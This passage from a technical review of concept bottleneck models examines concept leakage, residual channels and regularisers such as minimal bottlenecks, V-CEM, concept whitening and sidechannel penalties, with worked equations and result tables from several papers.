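With 35 concepts, steering to a realistic combination nearly doubled the concept layer's success rate. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from unrealistic requests rather than the layer. On the same task, the controller left about 85% of the other concepts unchanged but rarely added the target, which suggests that it hardly altered the molecule.

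Unlike Ismail and colleagues, Balaji and colleagues also checked whether switching on one concept changed the others. When they switched on one of the ten balanced concepts, the concept layer left 55% of the others unchanged, compared with 78% for the conditional VAE. Resetting each of the other concepts by a coin flip would leave about half unchanged. Invalid molecules may account for some of the changes, but the layer did not isolate one concept from the rest. The concept layer's figure rose to 63% when the concepts were uncorrelated. Balaji and colleagues suspect leakage, which they did not measure, and plan to replace their single-number concept codes with concept embeddings.

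### Checking a classifier's concepts with a generator

A generator can also show what a classifier's concept code responds to. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) builds a concept bottleneck for medical images on the latent codes of StyleGAN, a widely used GAN. An added encoder maps each image to 14 layers of 512 numbers, from which StyleGAN can rebuild it. Early layers control overall shape, and later layers control texture. Linear maps extract 32 features from each layer and combine them into concept predictions.

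To see what a concept refers to, the method moves the latent code along that concept's direction by a series of small and large amounts and generates an image each time. It marks the pixels that change most in each image and keeps the pixels marked in at least five images. Small moves alter few pixels, and large ones tend to also alter correlated features, so this threshold is meant to keep the area specific to the concept. If moving along "wing colour" recoloured the whole bird, a user would see that the code for that concept also contained other information. The generated images also show what a changed concept would look like, which saliency maps do not.

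Fang and colleagues tested the method on 3,611 skin images with seven concepts and on 224,316 chest X-rays with 14. Its average F1 score for concepts was 63% on the skin images, equal to the best competitor, which was also trained on marked locations. On the X-rays, the method scored 39%, the same as a plain concept bottleneck. The latent codes of a diffusion autoencoder gave worse concept predictions on the skin images. Fang and colleagues suggest that these codes may lack details needed to predict the concepts, because a diffusion autoencoder rebuilds an image from both a code and noise.

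A fixed rule diagnoses melanoma if the model predicts at least two of the seven concepts, and a lung abnormality if it predicts at least one of the 14. Because the rule counts yes-or-no answers, differences in probability that don't change those answers cannot affect the diagnosis. The evidence that the maps mark the right places is a set of example images in which they look sharper than those of competing methods. Many of the X-ray concept predictions being mapped are also wrong, as the F1 of 39% shows.

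### Language models with known and unknown concepts

Text generators can use the same design. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds units for concepts such as news topics to a language model. The units classified these concepts with accuracy within 1% of that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned for the same task. Users could change the units to steer the text towards sport or business. The text was similar in quality to an ordinary model's, as measured by how well the model predicts words.

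In August 2026, the company Guide Labs took the idea much further with Steerling-8B, a language model that fills in masked words block by block. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained it from the start with about 33,000 known concepts and further channels for unknown ones. The concept module sits just before the layer that scores each possible next word. The score for a word $y$ is a sum,

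$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever no concept accounts for. Suppose the word "striker" gets 2.0 from "sports", 0.5 from "Europe" and 0.3 from the remainder. Removing "sports" lowers its score from 2.8 to exactly 0.8, and a user can work this out without running the model again.

A concept's name can be incomplete even when the sum is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" code that also carries hidden information about gender. The code's contribution of 2.0 is still correct, but the name describes only part of what produced it. They classify leakage as a failure of the human description rather than of the account of the model's computation.

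There were too many concepts to label the text by hand, so language models tagged millions of documents. The team merged the tags into concepts, and a smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages. Each label applies to a whole passage of roughly 150 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), so the model has to learn which words express the concept.

To test the automatic names, nine people saw only the words most characteristic of a concept and tried to name it. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent list in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated from 1 to 5 how well each name fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. These results support the names as descriptions of the labelled text, but they do not show what the model's codes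 contain.

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models across a thousandfold range of computing power, with and without a concept module. The module imposed a small penalty that did not grow with scale. Larger models predicted concepts more accurately, separated known from unknown concepts better and left less of each prediction to the remainder. Steerling-8B, in which the module takes up 4% of the parameters, came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing.

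These trends are encouraging, but none of the measures directly tests for leakage. In one of them, a language model judges whether the words a concept most strongly promotes fit the concept's name. A "sports" code that mainly promotes sporting words could pass even if it also slightly favours "he" over "she".

### Adding named concepts to a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders approach the problem from the other side, by looking for concepts in a network that has already been trained without any. They expand the network's internal vector $v$ into a much longer code $z$, in which only a few numbers are active for any input. A common version minimises

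$$\|v-\hat v\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|,$$

where $\hat v$ is the reconstruction and the second term penalises activity. Each number in the code is a feature, and the hope is that many features will match a concept. No labels tie them to one, and Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that different random seeds produce different features.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 65,536 features learned from CLIP's image encoder. They rated how closely each feature's activity matched a phrase from a list of concepts. They then set each feature to a high value while a vision-language model described a blank white image, and compared the model's one-word answer with that phrase.

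Of the features, 38.7% scored above average on interpretability, 43.9% on steering, and 18.8% on both. If the two scores were unrelated, about 17.0% would be above average on both, so an interpretable feature is hardly more likely than others to control the output. The features covered 96% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts but only 73% and 55% of two larger lists related to the training images.

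Their method keeps the 30,000 features with the best combined scores and adds a small concept layer, supervised with labels from CLIP, for the requested concepts missing from that set. One loss trains the two parts to reconstruct $v$ together, and another trains each new unit to match its label. A third passes the reconstruction back through the concept encoder and penalises any concept that the encoder does not recover, which trains the decoder to express the concepts it receives.

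| Features | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All original | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and new together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Interpretability rose by 32% and steering by 14.5%, averaged over all models and measures. In the table, which covers one of the vision-language models, most of the gain appears to come from dropping weak features, since the kept features alone score almost the same as the final system. The new units are the easiest to interpret, but they steer slightly less well than the kept features. They contribute mainly by adding concepts the original autoencoder lacked.

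The kept features act as a residual code alongside the new concept units, and the training losses do not prevent both from storing the same concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues reduce this overlap by adding only concepts that no kept feature already represents, while AlignSAE, a similar method for language models, uses an orthogonality loss. But a concept that no single kept feature represents can still be spread across several of them. If a user switches off the new unit for that concept, the decoder may still receive the concept from the kept features.

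## Regularisers that keep other information out of concept codes

A penalty on the residual code can stop that code from repeating the concepts, but the concept codes may still store other information. Limiting that information requires a penalty on the concept codes.

### Sufficient and minimal codes

Almudévar and colleagues distinguish two properties. A code is sufficient if it contains everything about its concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else about the input. The colour logit whose magnitude stored position was sufficient but not minimal. A logit of 3 for every image would be minimal but useless. The concept loss rewards only sufficiency. A minimal code $Z_j$ for concept $C_j$ also satisfies

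$$I(Z_j;X\,|\,C_j)=0,$$

so someone who knows the true concept value can learn nothing more about the image from the code. This rules out information about the label, other concepts and the background alike.

Their minimal concept bottleneck model turns this condition into a penalty. The encoder outputs a distribution $p(z_j|x)$ for each code, and the extra information is

$$I(Z_j;X\,|\,C_j)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(z_j|x)}{p(z_j|c_j)}\right].$$

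The denominator is the distribution of codes over all images with the same concept value, which is hard to compute. The model therefore uses a simpler distribution, $q(z_j|c_j)$, which predicts the code from the concept value alone. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$I(Z_j;X\,|\,C_j)=\mathbb E\big[D_{KL}(p(z_j|x)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j))\big]-\mathbb E\big[D_{KL}(p(z_j|c_j)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j))\big].$$

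The last term subtracts a non-negative quantity, so the first term is an upper bound on the extra information. Training minimises this bound, weighted by $\gamma$, alongside the task and concept losses.

Both distributions are Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, so the divergence is half the squared distance between their means. For a yes-or-no concept, the target mean is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". If the encoder outputs a mean of 4.2 for a concept that is present, the penalty is $\tfrac12(4.2-3)^2=0.72$ nats. A graded concept has a target of 3 times its value, and a concept with several unordered values has one target vector for each value.

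The noise is essential because without it, an encoder could signal a leaked bit by shifting the code by 0.01, raising the penalty by only 0.00005 nats. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides such a small shift. Because the penalty is an upper bound on the leaked information, each leaked bit adds at least 0.69 nats to it, whereas in the earlier worked example the concept loss could rise by as little as 0.005. One bit about the label can lower the task loss by at most 0.69 nats, so in theory leakage should not reduce the total loss once $\gamma$ exceeds 1.

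### What the penalty removed

Almudévar and colleagues used incomplete concept sets in their experiments. On MPI3D, they used the object's shape as the label and left its horizontal and vertical position out of the concepts. They kept only images for which the concepts and horizontal position together determine the shape, so horizontal position was useful for the task and vertical position was not. On Shapes3D, the useful factors missing from the concepts were the colours of the floor and wall. On the other datasets, they withheld some of the annotated attributes.

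To measure leakage, they trained one classifier to predict a withheld factor from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the codes. The score is how much adding the codes reduces uncertainty about the factor, as a share of the factor's entropy. For example, if a factor has 3 bits of entropy, and adding the codes reduces the remaining uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.4, the score is 0.6/3, or 20%. The table gives this score for the useful factors, followed by task accuracy, both in percent.

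| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 | 1.5 / 91.6 |
| Plain bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| Concept embedding | 43.2 / 100.0 | 15.8 / 100.0 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 | 1.1 / 90.7 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 | 1.6 / 89.9 |
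| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 90.6 |
| Minimal, medium | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 0.9 / 90.1 |
| Minimal, strong | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

On MPI3D, the strongest penalty reduced leakage from 28.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard the lost accuracy as a failure, because every model predicted the MPI3D concepts perfectly, so the loss shows that the plain bottleneck had relied on information outside them. The hard bottleneck, whose label predictor receives only binary concept values, supports this reading, since its accuracy was almost the same, at 24.2%. These concepts therefore seem able to support an accuracy of only about a quarter. A user who needs the shape would still find such a model useless, and Espinosa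 Zarlenga disputes that leakage must be removed when doing so lowers accuracy this much.

The hard bottleneck's codes, before rounding, leaked as much as the plain bottleneck's. Rounding discards the extra information before it reaches the label predictor, but anyone who inspects the unrounded codes will still find it.

With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, the model reached perfect accuracy with a leakage score of 2.5%. The score probably understates the leakage because it tests floor colour and wall colour separately. The shape depends on both, so a code could reveal the shape while containing little information about either colour alone. The weak and medium penalties on MPI3D had weights of 1 and 3, which in theory should have been enough to outweigh any benefit from leakage. Either training did not reach the optimum or the software scales the losses differently from the printed objective.

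Information that was useless for the task was easier to remove. The plain bottleneck's codes scored 7.4% for vertical position on MPI3D and 20.6% for viewing angle on Shapes3D. The penalty reduced both scores to zero at all three strengths.

On CIFAR-10, leakage hardly changed, falling from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that complete removal is harder on varied images and depends on the capacity of the encoder, which had only two convolutional layers. The form of the penalty may also explain the result. An encoder that cannot tell whether a concept is present minimises the expected squared distance by outputting the probability-weighted average of the two targets, 3 and −3. This average is 1.8 if the concept is 80% likely to be present and 0.6 if it is 60% likely. The code therefore varies with how clear the evidence is, which can reveal other information about the image.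 All the models predicted the CIFAR-10 concepts with about 85% accuracy, so many codes must have varied in this way.

At full strength, the penalty lowered concept accuracy by only half a percentage point on CUB and AwA2 and did not change it on CIFAR-10.

### Corrections and Bayes' rule

Almudévar and colleagues also simulated an expert correcting concepts, either in random order or starting with the least certain. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting many concepts could increase the plain bottleneck's error. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty responded best to corrections, especially before every concept had been corrected. A stronger penalty helped mainly when the expert corrected many concepts. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little, they responded almost identically.

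Less leakage cannot be the whole reason, since the penalty barely reduced leakage on CIFAR-10. Corrections also work differently in minimal models. A correction sets the code to its target of 3 or −3, and the label predictor was trained on many codes near those values.

A standard bottleneck has no such target, so it relies on the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues, a workaround for inverting the sigmoid. Almudévar and colleagues object that inverting the sigmoid confuses two probabilities. The sigmoid gives the probability of the concept given the code, while a correction needs the distribution of codes given the concept. Bayes' rule relates them:

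$$p(z_j|c_j)=\frac{p(c_j|z_j)\,p(z_j)}{p(c_j)}.$$

Inverting the sigmoid ignores $p(z_j)$, how common each value of the code is. Suppose a logit is −4 for 50% of images, 1 for 40% and 6 for 10%. The sigmoid maps these logits to concept probabilities of 0.02, 0.73 and 0.998. By Bayes' rule, 73% of the images with the concept have a logit of 1 and only 25% have a logit of 6, but the percentile rule sets the logit to 6 whenever the concept is confirmed.

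They also criticise splitting a concept with several values into separate yes-or-no units. In a test with four classes of unequal size, the separate units favoured the most common class and often gave several classes probabilities close to 1. A minimal model that treated the classes as values of one concept gave more reliable probabilities.

### An information bottleneck that rewards the label

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, by Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), penalises a different quantity. With $V$ for an earlier layer's output and $\hat C$ for the concept codes, training maximises

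$$I(V;\hat C)+I(\hat C;Y)-\beta\,I(X;\hat C).$$

In practice, the first two terms become the usual concept and task losses. The penalty has no condition on the true concepts, so it also applies to the information that the codes are supposed to contain:

$$I(X;\hat C)=I(C;\hat C)+I(X;\hat C\,|\,C).$$

The penalty counts four bits for a colour code that also stores position, one for colour and three for position. But the objective also rewards information about the label. With $\beta=0.5$, the value used in the experiments, a leaked bit that predicts the label adds 1 to the objective, and the penalty subtracts only 0.5. The penalty therefore discourages information that helps with neither the concepts nor the task, but it can leave task leakage in place.

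The accuracy results are consistent with this. Galliamov and colleagues added two versions of the penalty to several kinds of bottleneck. On CUB, accuracy rose for all of them, for example from 70.8% to about 72.7% for a soft joint bottleneck. On aPY, a dataset of object photographs, the same design's accuracy rose from 79.7% to between 85% and 86%. On AwA2, the changes were small and some were negative.

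They measured leakage with impurity scores, which are higher when codes reveal more about other concepts than the true concepts do. For the soft joint bottleneck on CUB, the penalty lowered the score for individual codes from 4.7 to 2.0. When they removed the more predictive half of the concepts, it lowered the score only from 16.3 to 13.2. The incomplete concept set thus produced far more impurity with the penalty than the complete set did without it. These scores do not directly test for task leakage, which the objective can reward.

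It is also unclear whether the penalty works as intended. In estimates of $I(X;\hat C)$, plain bottlenecks sometimes compressed the input more than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that plain bottlenecks compress too indiscriminately and lose useful features. But if $I(X;\hat C)$ is higher with the penalty than without it, the penalty cannot have reduced leakage simply by compressing the codes. Tests of six values of $\beta$ were also inconclusive.

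The penalty made corrections more useful. It raised accuracy on CUB, averaged over the successive stages of correction, from 54% to about 65%. Each additional group of corrections improved the penalised model's accuracy, while the plain soft joint model became less accurate partway through.

### Concept vectors with a common centre

Concept embedding models present a harder case, because each concept has a whole vector that depends on the image even after a correction. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *V-CEM*, pull these vectors towards two learned centres per concept, $\mu_j^+$ for "present" and $\mu_j^-$ for "absent". If the encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean $\hat\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{jd}$ in $m$ dimensions, the penalty is

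$$\tfrac12\Big(\|\hat\mu_j-\mu_j\|^2+\sum_{d=1}^{m}\big(\sigma_{jd}^2-1-\ln\sigma_{jd}^2\big)\Big),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre for the concept's current value. This resembles the KL term of a VAE with a prior for each concept value, but the model has no decoder.

The penalty has the same basic form as the minimal bottleneck's, but De Santis and colleagues give it a weight of only 0.05. A 16-dimensional vector that differs from its centre by 0.5 in every dimension has a penalty of 2 nats, which adds 0.1 to the loss. The model can therefore keep a good deal of extra information when nobody corrects its concepts. When a person does correct a concept, the centre replaces the entire vector, erasing whatever the vector had stored about the image. With a weight of zero, the model behaves like a concept embedding model, and as the weight grows, it approaches a standard bottleneck.

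On CelebA, the task was to predict three attributes from seven others. V-CEM matched the concept embedding model's accuracy of 64.5%, while a standard bottleneck with a similar label predictor reached 51.0%. This advantage suggests that V-CEM's codes still held information beyond the seven concepts. Its codes also clustered less tightly by concept value than the standard bottleneck's, which is consistent with this interpretation. On a clustering measure with a maximum of 1, the concept embedding model scored 0.32, V-CEM 0.41 and the standard bottleneck 0.72.

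De Santis and colleagues then blended random noise into the inputs and corrected mistaken concepts. The corrections had little effect on the concept embedding model, because its corrected vectors still depended on the noisy input. They helped V-CEM about as much as they helped a standard bottleneck. The study tested no other kind of unfamiliar input, and V-CEM has no mechanism for detecting one.

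### Whitening and orthogonal directions

Geometric penalties restrict how codes are arranged and do not measure the information in them. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace a normalisation layer in an ordinary network with one that works in two steps. It first rescales and mixes the dimensions so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Any rotation preserves these properties, which is the same ambiguity that defeats unsupervised disentanglement. The layer therefore uses labelled examples to choose a rotation $Q$, whose column $q_j$ is the axis for concept $j$:

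$$\max_{Q^\top Q=I}\ \sum_j \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\in X_j} q_j^\top\,\psi(x),$$

where $\psi(x)$ is the whitened code and $X_j$ contains $n_j$ examples of the concept. The examples can come from a separate dataset. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise scenes and took the concepts from labelled objects in other photographs.

Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that of the original networks, and the average cosine similarity between codes for different concepts fell from 0.74 to 0.05. Training some dimensions to classify the concepts, as a concept bottleneck does, left the similarity at about 0.74. A network can therefore recognise concepts well even when the codes for different concepts point in similar directions.

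Whitening rules out linear correlation between concept codes, even when the concepts themselves are correlated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strict for pairs such as "airplane" and "sky", and suggest allowing correlation within groups of related concepts. Whitening is also too lenient in one respect, because the colour logit that stores position in its magnitude is uncorrelated with a separate position code, so whitening could allow both.

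The leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in whitened networks has another cause. Each dimension in an image network is a grid of values, one for each region of the image. A purity check that reduced the grid to a single number gave good scores, but the classifier that exposed the leakage used the whole grid, as later layers do, and was over 95% accurate.

Other methods penalise overlap between concept representations without whitening the layer. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) adds such a penalty during bottleneck training. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* applies one to concept directions in an already trained network. For two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8, its loss is $2\times0.8^2=1.28$. The loss is zero when the directions are at right angles.

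Making concept directions orthogonal helps when someone edits a code. In an image generator, moving along the original "necktie" direction also added a mustache and glasses, while moving along the orthogonal direction added mainly the necktie. However, as with the orthogonality loss in generators, two concepts can still share information when their directions are orthogonal.

A second experiment tested removing a concept's direction from a network's codes. The researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to rely on it. White boxes often appeared alongside the timestamps. Removing the original timestamp direction sharply reduced accuracy on clean photographs. Removing the orthogonal direction instead kept accuracy high on clean photographs and raised it on photographs with timestamps, where the uncorrected network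 had done poorly.

### Anchoring a concept so that it can be removed

A concept can be deleted only if its axis contains nothing else of value and the concept is not also stored elsewhere. The penalties on extra information address only the first requirement. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) try to meet both by choosing the concept's location before training.

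One experiment used a small autoencoder that turns a colour's red, green and blue values into a code $z$ of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1. For examples labelled "red", the loss includes $1-z\cdot v$, where $v$ is the unit vector along the first axis. This term is zero when the code lies exactly on that axis. The other dimensions are then all zero, so red is encoded only in the first. Another term spreads all codes apart. About 83 labelled examples, 0.09% of the training samples, were enough to anchor red to the first axis.

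Fraser and Wielopolski then tried two ways of removing red. Suppression subtracts the part of a code that points towards red, so $(0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$ becomes $(0, 0.6, 0, 0)$. Ablation permanently sets the weights into and out of the red axis to zero. The table shows the increase in mean squared error for red and its opposite, cyan.

| Training | Suppression: red / cyan | Ablation: red / cyan |
|---|---|---|
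| Anchor only | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.34 |
| Anchor and reserved axis | 0.21 / 0.00 | 0.34 / 0.00 |

With only an anchor, ablation damaged cyan as much as red, because nothing had stopped the network from using the same axis for both. The second version added penalties, strongest early in training, that pushed every colour off the axis before the anchor pulled red back onto it. Ablation then removed red and left cyan intact. The error for red was close to the $\tfrac13$ expected if the decoder replaced it with a random colour, so little usable information about red seems to have remained elsewhere.

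These figures come from models selected from 60 training runs for how specifically removal affected red. Ablation was less consistent across runs than suppression. Colours are also an unusually easy case because each input is three numbers and the labels are clear. Fraser and Wielopolski hope to anchor concepts in language models, but residual connections in those models carry information around individual layers and might let a concept bypass its anchor.

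## Residual channels: letting other information reach the label predictor

When the concept set is incomplete, some researchers deliberately add a residual channel to supply the missing information. The channel passes a residual code $z$ to the label predictor along with the concept codes $\hat c$, so that $\hat y=f(\hat c,z)$. The result is called a hybrid or concept-residual model. Such a channel would be a problem for anyone trying to delete a concept, because information about the concept could reach the label predictor without passing through its anchored axis.

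A residual channel can raise accuracy substantially. On AwA2 reduced to nine concepts, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 68.2% accuracy for a hard bottleneck, 91.8% for a bottleneck with 20 residual units and 92.5% for an unrestricted network. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76.2%, so the residual units probably supplied most of the gain over the hard bottleneck.

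Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder term from their language model. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 with the term. The concepts' measured share of each prediction rose to 100%, but only because the model had no other term that could contribute.

In a GlanceNet, the residual code only helps the decoder rebuild the image. If the label predictor also receives this code, it may stop using the concepts. The earlier task was to find red squares in the left half, with only shape and colour annotated. Ideally, the residual code would store which half the shape is in, and the predictor would combine this with the two concepts. But the residual code could instead store the label itself. The concept codes would still be accurate and both losses would be just as low, but correcting a concept would no longer change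 the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues warned in 2022 that adding unlabelled units to a bottleneck can raise its accuracy but makes corrections much less effective.

A correction can also make the prediction worse. Suppose the label is the colour, the colour unit is wrong for one image in ten, and the residual code marks those images. A predictor that reverses the colour on marked images is always right. If a person corrects the colour, the mark remains, so the predictor reverses the correct value and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting concepts while the residual code stays fixed can increase the expected squared error by any amount.

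### Switching the channel off

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe most of these designs with one general model. One network predicts the concepts $c$ from the image, another predicts the residual code $z$, and a label predictor combines them:

$$p(y|x)=\sum_{c,z}p(c|x)\,p(z|x)\,p(y|c,z).$$

The designs differ mainly in what $z$ is. It can be a vector of unlabelled numbers or, in a concept embedding model, the "present" and "absent" vectors of every concept. In the Concept Memory Reasoner, $z$ selects one of several learned logic rules, which the model applies to the concepts.

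This is the normal mode. In bottleneck mode, the model replaces $p(z|x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every image, so the image can affect the label only through the concepts. This common distribution can be the average over the training images, or the model can learn it. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same prediction:

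$$\text{SIS}=\mathbb E_x\big[\mathbb 1[y_x=\bar y_x]\big],$$

where $y_x$ is the prediction in normal mode, $\bar y_x$ is the prediction in bottleneck mode, and $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Debot and Marra's text describes the score as how often the prediction changes, but their formula counts how often it stays the same. A high score therefore means that the model seldom depends on the channel.

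For a score estimated from $n$ independent test cases, they use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the probability of an error of $\epsilon$ or more:

$$P\big(|\widehat{\text{SIS}}-\text{SIS}|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

In their example, a score of 60% on 1,000 cases has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, which is too narrow. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\epsilon=\sqrt{\ln 40/2000}\approx0.043$, so the interval runs from about 56% to 64%. An interval of two points either way would take about 4,600 cases.

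The score also depends on how common each label is. In the task about red squares on the left, only four of the 32 toy images have the label "yes". If the residual code stores the label and the predictor ignores the concepts, bottleneck mode always gives "no" and agrees with normal mode on 28 images, so the SIS is 87.5%. A model that combines both concepts with position gets the same score, because its modes also disagree on only four images, half of the red squares.

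### Penalising dependence on the channel

Debot and Marra turn the comparison into a training penalty. For each example, the label predictor runs once with the image's own residual code and once with the common one. Training then maximises

$$\log p(y|c,x)+\alpha\log p(c|x)-\beta\,\text{DIV}\big(p(y|c,x)\,\|\,p(\bar y|c,x)\big),$$

where DIV is any measure of the difference between the two predictions, such as total variation distance. If normal mode gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and bottleneck mode gives it 0.6, this distance is 0.3. The weight $\beta$ lets a user choose how much accuracy to give up for less dependence on the channel.

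The penalty was tested on two tasks. On CelebA, the models predicted "male", "young" and "attractive" from the other attributes, which do not fully determine them. On MNIST-Addition, the models predicted the sum of two handwritten digits, and the concepts identify each digit, which is enough to compute the sum. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values on both tasks. They relied on the channel even on MNIST-Addition, where they could have added the digits from the concepts alone. With the penalty, the MNIST-Addition models kept their high accuracy and hardly used the channel.

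On CelebA, moderately reducing dependence on the channel lowered accuracy only slightly, but larger reductions lowered it more. A model with a linear label predictor was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Many of its largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed residual units when it was trained without the penalty, whereas the largest weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair" when it was trained with the penalty. Weights are only a rough guide to influence, because a residual unit whose values vary widely can have a large effect through a small weight. Corrections also improved accuracy more in models trained with the penalty.

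The SIS covers only the residual channel. A model could score 100% while its concept codes leaked extra information, so Debot and Marra rounded every predicted concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor.

*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) addresses incomplete concept sets by adding residual directions and then searching for concepts that match them. Debot and Marra adapted its training scheme, which trains a predictor to predict the label from the concepts alone and lets the residual channel add to its score. On CelebA, this raised the SIS only slightly.

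### Why a linear predictor may need the channel

A model may use the channel even when its concepts contain everything about the label. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two. In the toy world, with $c_1$ for "red" and $c_2$ for "square", the label is "yes" for red circles and blue squares. A linear predictor computes $w_1c_1+w_2c_2+b$ and answers "yes" if the result is positive. To get all four combinations right, it needs

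$$b<0,\quad w_1+w_2+b<0,\quad w_1+b>0,\quad w_2+b>0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b<0$, and adding the last two gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$. No weights satisfy both, so the predictor gets at most three of the four combinations right.

Two residual units solve the problem. One is 1 only for red circles, the other is 1 only for blue squares, and the predictor outputs "yes" if their sum exceeds one half. The two concepts fully determine the values of both units, so the channel only supplies combinations of concepts that the linear layer cannot compute.

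Debot and Marra use this example to separate two kinds of interpretability. A model has functional interpretability if a person can follow the step from its codes to the label, as with a linear layer or a short list of rules. It has representation interpretability to the extent that its predictions depend only on codes with a human meaning. A linear layer that predicts the label from one unnamed residual unit has only functional interpretability, while a large neural network that uses only concepts has only representation interpretability. In the XOR task, replacing the linear layer with a small neural network removes the need for the residual channel but makes the final step harder to follow.

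On MNIST-Addition, models with linear predictors were accurate only when they depended wholly on the residual channel. The Concept Memory Reasoner did no better at first, although a large enough set of rules can express addition. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from decision trees fitted to the true concepts, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost independent of the channel. For this task, the trade-off between accuracy and independence came from the choice of label predictor and from how the model learned its rules.

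### Overlap between concepts and residual

Other researchers try to change what the residual code contains. In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) call concept information that the residual code repeats "concept-residual overlap". They reduce it by penalising the mutual information between the concepts and the residual code.

The same group set out such a penalty in an earlier paper, *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023). A second network learns a distribution $q(z|c)$ that predicts the residual code from the concepts. The penalty compares its predictions for real pairs with its predictions for pairs that combine the concepts of one image with the residual code of another:

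$$\mathbb E_{p(c,z)}\big[\log q(z|c)\big]-\mathbb E_{p(c)\,p(z)}\big[\log q(z|c)\big].$$

Suppose one residual number is 1 for red images and −1 for blue ones, and $q$ is a Gaussian with the correct mean and a standard deviation of 1. Shuffling gives half the images a number that is off by 2, which lowers the average log-probability by 1 nat. This drop is the penalty, and it is somewhat above the true mutual information of 0.69 nats. If the number stored only position, shuffling would make no difference, so the penalty would be zero. The penalty is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if $q$ is accurate.

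The 2023 experiments compared this penalty with no penalty and with whitening, which removes only linear correlation. Three tests replaced part of a trained model's code with the true concepts, the concepts predicted for another random image, or a random residual code. If a model uses its concepts, the wrong ones should greatly reduce its accuracy. For CIFAR-100, the concepts were 20 broad groups of five classes each, so knowing the true group gives a one-in-five chance of naming the class. The table shows accuracy in percent.

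| Dataset | Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No residual | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| | No penalty | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| | Whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| | Mutual information | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
| CUB | No residual | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| | No penalty | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| | Whitening | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| | Mutual information | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
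| OAI | No residual | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
| | No penalty | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
| | Whitening | 71 | 90 | 38 | 56 |
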